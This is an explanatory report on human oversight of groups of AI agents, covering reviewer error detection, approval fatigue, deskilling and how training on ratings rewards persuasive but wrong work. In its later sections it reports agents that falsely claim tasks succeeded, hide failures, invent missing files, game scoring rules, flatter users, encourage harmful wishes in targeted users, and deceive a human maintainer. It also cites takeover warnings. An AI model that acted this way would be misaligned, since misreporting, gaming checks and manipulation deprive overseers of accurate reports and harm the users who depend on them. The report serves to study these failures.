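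### Choosing where to store a correction

| | Memory | Instructions and skills | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can help with the next task | Takes an edit and, ideally, a test | Takes more training |
| Undoing it | Delete the entry | Restore the old version | Retrain, or return to an earlier copy of the model |
| Reach | Any agent that searches the store | Agents that have the instruction or skill | Agents trained on the reward |
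| Harm from one wrong comment | Mostly limited to tasks that seem similar | Can affect every task that uses the instruction | Diluted by other rewards, but hard to find afterwards |

Deleting an entry from memory may not be enough to undo its effects, although feedback looks easier to undo in memory than in instructions or rewards. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) points out that a wrong rule shapes the agent's actions, and the records of those actions remain after someone deletes the rule. If the agent later draws lessons from those records, it may arrive at the same rule again. In the headphones case, the agents could learn from old reports that subtracted refunds twice and keep making that mistake.

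One study compared agents that stored the rules they inferred with agents that kept only the records and worked out fresh guidance for each task. The agents that discarded their guidance did better in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The rules were the agents' own, with no human feedback, and the evidence that errors recur through stored rules is only a statistical association. Still, the results are a reason to keep the reviewer's original comment next to any rule an agent derives from it, and to mark the reports that followed a bad rule.

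The company also has to decide which agents should receive "include refunds". Sending it only to the database agent fixes the query, but doesn't tell the planner and the analyst whether refunds have been subtracted. If all three receive the same words, the database agent and the analyst could both subtract refunds. A better choice is to tell the database agent "subtract refunds from revenue" and the other two "the revenue figures you receive already exclude refunds". The analyst then has no reason to subtract them again, and can question a figure that looks too high.

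## How well reviewers catch agents' errors

The refund rule gets into the database agent's instructions only if a reviewer notices that the refunds are missing. Most agents in use depend on this kind of check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation. Experiments on how well people catch agents' errors are recent, mostly small, and mostly limited to single agents. In these experiments, reviewers miss many of the errors that have no visible sign, and they often feel sure of their verdicts.

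### Checking a finished trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, the group of web, coding and file agents described earlier. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and were already familiar with agents.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. People and agents together got this wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of them, the agents couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the right answer.

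The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished trace: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listing the requirements for the answer and the agents' assumptions. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process. A flowchart of the headphones report would show a request for net revenue, a query and a subtraction, all sensible. The misunderstanding would appear only in a list of assumptions, as "net revenue means total sales".

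In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants judged four answers, two right and two wrong, with each display.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
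| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7) when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses a difference relative to how much individual results vary:

g = J × (mean with new display − mean with ordinary display) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. Participants rejected wrong answers 41 seconds faster with the new display, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

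With only 12 participants, these estimates are very uncertain. The first three intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect on speed or accuracy. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers, two with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

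The rise in misplaced confidence may have come from the green ticks beside each requirement. The researchers prepared the display by hand and followed the agents' account, so a requirement that the agents wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants could search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference in results between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't check that thoroughly in everyday work.

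### Errors that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied silent defects directly in *Looks Fine to Me*. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and visibly failed the required checks in two. The instructions warned that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code.

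Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable data. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so another set of defects could have given a very different average.

The headphones mistake was in the easiest task. Code that totalled a member's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The table tracks all 71 cases through the stages of a successful check, with examples from this task.

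| Stage | Cases that reached it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 | Rerunning the supplied example |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | Testing a cancelled charge |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | Testing a charge with an equal refund |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | Seeing that the balance should be zero |
| Fixed it | 26 | Subtracting the refund and testing again |

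Participants fixed the two remaining defects without a targeted test. The biggest loss was between the first two stages. In 23 cases, participants took only a generic step, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, their own test exposed the defect, but they didn't realise what the result meant.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had resolved the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases with an unresolved defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative, since people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. They also typed for a smaller share of the time on the tasks where they resolved it, which may mean that they stopped to read and think. A company deciding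 which approvals to trust would learn more from how long reviewers looked and what they tested than from how confident they felt.

More skilled programmers resolved more silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

People seemed to look harder after a visible failure, but not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved one of 11 (9.1%). The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The study's totals imply one more success after a visible failure than these two groups contain. If it belonged to the second group, that group's rate would double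 to 18%.

### Shortcuts in everyday review

Developers face the same problem at work, with more code and less time. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. They put most of their effort into instructions and plans beforehand and review afterwards. For the review they relied on four shortcuts, each of which would have let the headphones report through.

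Some reviewers treated a good plan as a sign of good work, because a plan is much quicker to read than the code. The planner asked for net revenue, which would have reassured them. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but the faulty query ran without an error. Still others skimmed the output and the agent's explanation for anything odd, which would catch this error only if the reviewer remembered the returns.

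The last was to trust the agent on work the developer didn't know well. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had learned within the past month, after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is reassuring only if the agents make different mistakes. Two agents that each miss 40% of errors will both miss 16% if their misses are independent, but 40% if they miss the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that a panel of nine model judges can be worth only about two independent votes.

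Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. Developers also checked less when little was at stake, such as in a prototype, while one who worked on a larger system read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Interviews also can't show how often a shortcut fails. In the silent-defect experiment, where the code always passed its checks, participants left 61% of the defects unresolved, which gives some idea of how often the second shortcut fails.

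These habits overlap with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People can take shortcuts deliberately to save time, but they may not notice automation bias. In interviews before their experiment, one user told Dissanayake and colleagues that they knowingly skipped checks, and another said they might do so without realising when busy.

### Approval fatigue

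People also approve individual actions, such as running a command or deleting a file, while agents work. After enough approval requests, they "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on how well reviewers catch agents' errors. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and six testers refused a command that the checker allowed.

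Anthropic published these figures to justify making the checker the default in its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment where none of their own projects were at risk, which may have made them careless. Even so, the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue, and reviewers in real work could do much better than the 13.6% detection rate but still miss most errors.

Reviewers miss some errors because approval requests don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so a user approving a script called setup.py, for example, couldn't tell from the name what it would delete.

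A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, most of which are probably harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), so some may now pay attention selectively instead of routinely clicking to approve.

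People are also much less likely to approve plans. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. Some of those rejections must reflect preferences rather than errors, but they show that people do push back when they can judge a whole proposal. That favours asking for a few meaningful decisions over many small ones. But that wouldn't have helped with the headphones report. A query that only reads sales data is harmless as an action, so there is no reason for a tired reviewer or an automatic checker for dangerous commands to stop it.

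### Whether oversight erodes the skill it needs

The worry that automation weakens its supervisors is much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983) described industrial operators whose remaining job was to monitor an automatic system and take over when it failed. Operators need cognitive skills to diagnose the fault and manual skills to take over, but both deteriorate without use. The irony of automation is that the more the system does by itself, the less prepared the operator is for the failures that still need a person.

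Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so the user gradually shifts from doing the work to approving it. An approver gets less practice at the task and understands less of what is going on, and so lacks the skill and context to catch a rare, serious error when it occurs. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that training on the resulting careless approvals could make the agents worse too.

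Their position paper reports no new experiment, so its argument depends on evidence from elsewhere. The silent-defect study gives reasonable support for the part about skill. Better programmers caught more defects, so a reviewer who lost that skill would presumably catch fewer. The claim that using or overseeing AI causes the loss is harder to establish.

The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken people's skills comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, the share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost clinical skill. The study wasn't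 randomised, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections: the patients seen before and after the AI's introduction differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly.

Experiments on whether AI help weakens people's skills have had mixed results. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 people by Shen and Tamkin, in which novice programmers with AI help ended up weaker at understanding, reading and debugging code. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help did worse after it was removed, although they may have been weaker to begin with. How much they still reasoned for themselves mattered more than how often they asked. But in the randomised experiment of *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), access to an AI assistant didn't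 significantly lower later test scores. The assistant gave full solutions only on request, and fewer than 40% of participants who had the assistant but no other intervention ever requested one.

None of these studies followed people who oversaw agents for months or years, although the argument concerns oversight that long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents caught silent defects about as well as others. This is weak evidence that the skill doesn't erode rapidly, and equally weak evidence that practice at supervising improves it.

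Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is under way. This difference makes the task harder but doesn't rule out learning it. In the silent-defect study, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting three more. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks as often as before, but more of those checks suited the task. Practice may account for part of the improvement.

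### When human help improves results, and what might improve it further

Reviewers who miss errors can still be useful. Mozannar and colleagues' agents completed far more tasks when a simulated human with a written solution helped them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues in which collaborating with real users also improved agents' results. But they also cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

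These findings can all be true because a person helps most by supplying something the agents lack, as the finance reviewer does with the returns, and helps little or does harm by second-guessing work the agents do better. The review covers many kinds of AI and mostly older systems, so its average is a poor forecast for any particular group of agents.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to help reviewers. Before reading the report, the finance reviewer could write down roughly what the headphones should have earned, so that the agents' figure doesn't become the starting point. The company could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, require regular work without AI, rotate people between tasks, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. The researchers took some of these ideas from earlier work and added others, but didn't test them on people who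 oversee agents.

Some proposed remedies have indirect support. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that forced people to think before accepting AI advice reduced over-reliance, though people rated them less favourably than easier designs. *Designing Against Deskilling* found that feedback on learners' own thinking led them to hand over less of the work to AI. Planting errors for reviewers to find would give them the kind of feedback that preceded the improvement in the silent-defect study. It would also let an employer monitor its staff, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Someone would also have to remove each planted error before the agents stored it in memory.

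Another common proposal is to make checking easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which people engaged more with an AI's output when it was easier to verify or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. But participants caught no more wrong answers with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display, which was designed to make checking easier. This may be because reviewers need evidence that would look different if the work were wrong, as the stages in the silent-defect study suggest. For the headphones report, this evidence could be the refund total printed next to the revenue figure, which a reviewer can read in seconds without knowing the query language.

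### The EU's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. This requirement does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

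Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can. The experiments support this objection. Participants in the silent-defect study had the full requirements, a warning about the tests, and the code, which they could change, but they still left most of the defects in place. A company could technically comply by giving a reviewer the same things, but it would have to measure how many errors the reviewer catches to find out whether the oversight works.

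### What carries over to groups of agents

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study reviewed the work of a group of agents, but they saw it as one list of steps and never had to identify which agent had made a mistake. The coding studies involved one agent at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing AI suggestions apply to autonomous actions.

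The most direct evidence on a group at work is in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026). One scientist directed a lead agent and several specialist agents through three X-ray experiments that took more than 50 hours. Language models then read the complete transcripts to identify who had made, caught and fixed each error.

The scientist caught 12% of the specialist agents' detected errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The agents caught the rest, including many of their own. These shares can't be compared directly with the 39% detection rate for silent defects, because the transcripts don't record errors that everyone missed. The study also covers only one scientist. Human annotators who checked samples of the models' reconstructions confirmed between 62% and 86% of them.

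The scientist often caught kinds of errors that the agents had missed. In one case, the lead agent had confirmed a setting that should have let the agents place measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, but the scientist saw in a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agents then found the fault in the code and fixed it. The lead agent also caught an error by the scientist, who had supplied a value that was off by a factor of ten. Luthra and colleagues conclude that agents tend to diagnose problems from code and logs, while a person checks whether the results make physical sense.

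Other effects of working in groups are still guesses. Longer traces and more approval requests should make fatigue worse, and agents that repeat one another's assumption could make an error look well supported. The finding about visible failures suggests another risk, because one agent often repairs another's failed query before anyone sees it. If visible failures prompt people to check more carefully, these repairs would remove that prompt and leave the reviewer with only the errors the agents missed. An experiment could test this by showing some reviewers a list of the repaired failures and hiding it from others.

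## How agents learn to please the people who rate them

Some of the people whose ratings train the agents miss errors. Training makes highly rated work more common, regardless of why it was rated highly. If a reviewer can't see an error, hiding it gets the same rating as fixing it, so the ratings give an agent no reason to fix it.

A wrong answer can score higher than a right one. Suppose the headphones group subtracts the refunds in 80% of its reports and warns that some returns may still be missing. In the other 20%, it leaves the refunds out and states its figures confidently. Reviewers approve 55% of the correct reports, because the warning makes them look unfinished, and 70% of the wrong ones, because only 30% of reviewers remember the returns.

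Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for what training does to such a mixture in the ideal case:

P(new) = P(old) × e^(β × r) / Z

Here P is the share of one kind of report, r is its score, β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and Z makes the shares add up to 1. If the scores equal the approval rates and β is 10, the share of wrong reports rises from 20% to 53%. Overall approval rises too, from 58% to 63%, so a company that tracked only approval would think the group had improved. The starting mixture matters a lot, since the same training would raise a 1% share of wrong reports to only about 4%.

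Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is wrong. They took questions in which the user suggests a false answer, collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Selecting the best-scoring reply from a larger pool then produced more agreement on those questions and less on the others, so whether ratings encourage flattery or correction depends on the question. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, as the finance reviewer does.

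Flattery also seems to work on people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that flattery was associated with success in conversations where one side tried to persuade the other, with odds ratios of 1.83 and 2.49 in two analyses. An odds ratio of 1.83 corresponds to a rise from a 50% chance of success to about 65%. Models used flattery more often than human persuaders did.

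### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on ratings. The team trained small models to answer questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer, and to write programs. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Nobody told them whether the model had produced the work before or after the training. Approval rose in all three tests, while correctness barely changed.

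| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests for each problem | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming score was modeled on how people check code, mostly with a few simple tests. After training, the model's incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass every test the students devised. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

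Faults in the training may explain much of it, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models had scored answers without seeing the story. The model that wrote the answers saw only the beginning, which lacked the necessary information in about 86% to 88% of cases. It had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it could raise its score only by sounding right. They repeated the training with the general reward model, using complete stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. They didn't repeat the tests on people, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

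The figures in the table are therefore poor estimates of how much ordinary training misleads people. They are more informative about training in which the scorer lacks the facts. For example, a finance reviewer who has never seen the refunds table is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the story.

### Finding the users who are easy to please

Users' ratings differ from paid workers' ratings because an agent often knows something about the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

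One agent tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned it. Over several rounds of training, the agent learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another test, users asked a therapy chatbot to support harmful wishes, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such support, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed.

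The simulated users followed the researchers' assumptions about who gives bad ratings, so the study shows what agents can learn from such ratings in training, not how common the ratings are. The result still matters for agents that remember their reviewers, because a group that keeps separate notes on each accountant could learn which of them never ask about refunds. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) explains that, in theory, an agent that can't tell its users apart will learn to suit the average of them.

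### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, the problem appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the underlying model, GPT-4o, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its early assessment, OpenAI also named changes to memory and fresher data as possible contributors.

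OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. Users in a small trial liked the new model, and automatic tests of its behaviour looked good, but neither the trial nor the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

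Other developers have become wary of training models directly on ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chat model whose developers tried to predict which replies would get a thumbs up. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, and seldom gave one to a clarifying question. The developers concluded that training directly on these predictions would reward flattery and long answers, and they now use the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking replies.

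### Tests on newer models and agents

The example closest to a working agent comes from Cursor, which makes coding software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains its coding agent on users' reactions as often as every five hours. In a trial with users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

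The agent also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor used to discard any example with an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the scoring rules to stop both behaviors.

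Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users need the code to work. That is fair for failures that users notice, but both of these tricks exploited the scoring rules without fooling anyone about the code, and the company's monitoring revealed the excess questions.

Agents also conceal failures in tests that involve no ratings. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken file reader or a document that didn't exist. They counted a case as deceptive if

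Φ(report, goal) > Φ(trace, goal)

where Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In other words, the report looks like a success but the trace shows a failure. With the file reader broken, the share of answers that didn't mention the failure ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. Some agents invented the missing file and saved it. These are 2025 models, and the test doesn't show whether ratings, other training or the wording of the task caused the behaviour. Demands for a strict answer format made it more frequent, which suggests that the wording matters.

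Experiments that change the reward give mixed results. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. With stubborn listeners, the number of made-up claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. That reward targeted persuasion itself, which is a stronger push than a rating for good work. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), an agent with a motive to deceive did so in 51% of cases before any extra training. Rewarding it for business results didn't clearly raise that rate, while one form of training towards honesty cut it to 40%. Training was limited, so more might have had a larger effect.

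An agent can also give in to a reviewer within a single task. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found more sycophancy when agents received feedback and reconsidered their answers than when they answered once. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that damage correct work after a false accusation. If a sales manager wrongly complained that the headphones report should ignore refunds, such an agent might stop subtracting them.

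### When tired approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues connect this problem to fatigue. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because the explanation reads well, when an alert one might have examined the plan and rejected it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review less likely, so later approvals are worse evidence of good work, and the cycle repeats. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as the developer measures approval instead of whether the work is correct and has been checked.

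In the headphones example, the effect of training depends on how attentive the reviewers are. If alert reviewers catch 60% of the missing refunds, they approve only 40% of the wrong reports, and the formula predicts that training will cut the share of wrong reports from 20% to 5%. If tired reviewers catch only 30%, it predicts that the share will rise to 53%. Training raises the share whenever reviewers catch less than 45%, because wrong reports are then more likely to be approved than right ones.

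Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its steps is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers become less attentive | Testers of Claude Code refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session |
| Developers train on users' reactions | OpenAI and Cursor have both done so |
| Training on poor ratings rewards hidden errors | Experiments with simulated users, and a disputed one with real people |
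| The trained agents make reviewers less attentive | Indirect: people prefer and trust chat models that flatter them |
| The harm grows with each round | A prediction |

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Paul Christiano, who helped to invent training on human ratings and now sits on OpenAI's board, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. In Field's summary, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that training rewards models for high scores instead of teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said that AI systems can recognise tests and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

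This is an expert's forecast, and the step from gaming a score to taking over is much larger than anything in these experiments. Christiano's main example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety test and used a fake user to win over the software's maintainer. The agent deceived a human reviewer to complete its task, so the case doesn't show that it learned to deceive from people's ratings.

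### Writer agents and shared scores

In a group, one agent may make an error and another may hide it. Suppose the database agent returns its table with a note that the figures exclude refunds, and the analyst agent drops the note because the report reads better without it. The reviewer then sees the figures with no warning that they are incomplete, even if neither agent meant to deceive anyone.

A shared score would reinforce this. Suppose, as before, that the reviewer approves 55% of reports with a warning and 70% of reports without one. If three agents split one point for each approved report, each earns an average of about 0.18 points per report with the warning and 0.23 without it. The database agent scores higher when the analyst deletes its note, and over many rounds it may stop writing notes. Scoring each agent separately wouldn't help if the scores still came only from the reviewer's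 approval.

Direct evidence for this is hard to find. The experiments above trained single models, and none measured what the agents in a group conceal from a shared reviewer. Guo and colleagues found more concealment when an agent had to fetch a document and then use it for a second task, but a single agent did both. Mitchell and colleagues give a reason to expect the problem, though not a measurement of it, when they warn that planners, executors and evaluators can obscure important information before a person sees any output.

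A group also allows defences that a single agent doesn't. The company could send the database agent's notes straight to the reviewer, so that the analyst can't remove them. It could also reward a separate checking agent for finding errors that are later confirmed, instead of for approved reports.

### Later ratings, outcome checks and assisted reviewers

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. OpenAI said in its first statement about GPT-4o, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Cursor already checks whether an agent's edits remain in the code, and expects that users of longer-running agents will judge less often but on complete results. The finance reviewer could rate the headphones report after the company closes its accounts, when the missing refunds would be obvious. But waiting makes ratings scarcer and helps only with errors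 that are eventually discovered. A traveller whose ticket doesn't exist will find out at the airport, but one whom the agent talked out of the trip may never learn that the booking tool had failed.

Developers can also replace approval with a check of the outcome. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on whether answers were actually correct, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong ones misled people far less often. The check has to be thorough, because the programs that fooled the students came from models trained on a check that was too easy to pass. Where no complete check exists, Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing agents' summaries with the raw logs and setting some impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether the agents admit they can't do them. They would train on approvals only after auditing them against independent measures of review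 quality.

Models can help reviewers by criticising answers, writing tests or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested such help on errors that training has made persuasive. They tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity but did little better than guessing, although the method had worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the booking agent from lying about its bookings, but it then learned to discourage people from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

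A model that read only the finished headphones report would probably approve it too. To find what the analyst had left out, it would need the refunds table, and it would need permission to tell the reviewer. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligent system.

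## What human review of many agents costs

Sending the database agent's notes straight to the reviewer and comparing summaries with the raw logs would make errors harder to hide, but would also give people more to read. Reviewing takes hours that people could spend on other work, and the company may also pay for each judgement. Agents have to wait for answers, and reviewers who move between agents lose concentration each time they switch.

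### The price of a judgement

Current prices for crowdworkers' and experts' judgements of agents are hard to find. One recent figure for skilled people's time comes from *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), in which developers received $50 for a research session of 60 to 80 minutes, or $37.50 to $50 an hour. At the lower rate, a four-minute review would cost $2.50, and the 27 minutes that experts needed to find each fault in the Who&When traces would cost about $17. But the developers were already paid a salary by the company where the study took place, so their time probably costs the company more.

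*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, one judgement per report generally isn't enough to determine how accurate the agents are. The company then needs repeated judgements, or an expert to settle disagreements. If two people judge every report and a third settles the 30% on which they disagree, each report takes 2.3 reviews on average, which raises the average cost per report from $2.50 to $5.75.

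### The time it takes to read a trace

Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words of output for a single user request and an average reading speed of 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading all the output from one request would take more than 13 minutes. If the planner, the database agent and the analyst each wrote that much, the finance reviewer would need 40 minutes to read it all before starting to check it.

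Some traces are far longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* left out seven failed runs of more than 200,000 characters each because nobody reads that much in one pass. At the same reading speed, each one would take over two hours. Reviewers of such runs have to rely on summaries or samples.

### How many agents one person can run

In research on supervising robots, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) estimated how many robots one person can run, a number they called fan-out. Applied to agents, the formula is

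fan-out = (time an agent can be left alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each intervention takes five minutes, one person can oversee five agents, helping the other four while the first works.

The formula assumes that the agents are alike, that they need help one at a time, and that someone knows when an agent needs it. A robot stuck against a wall is easy to notice, but the database agent that left out the refunds never got stuck. Judged by its requests for help, that agent needs no attention, so the formula would set no limit on how many agents like it one person could supervise.

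### Questions that arrive at random

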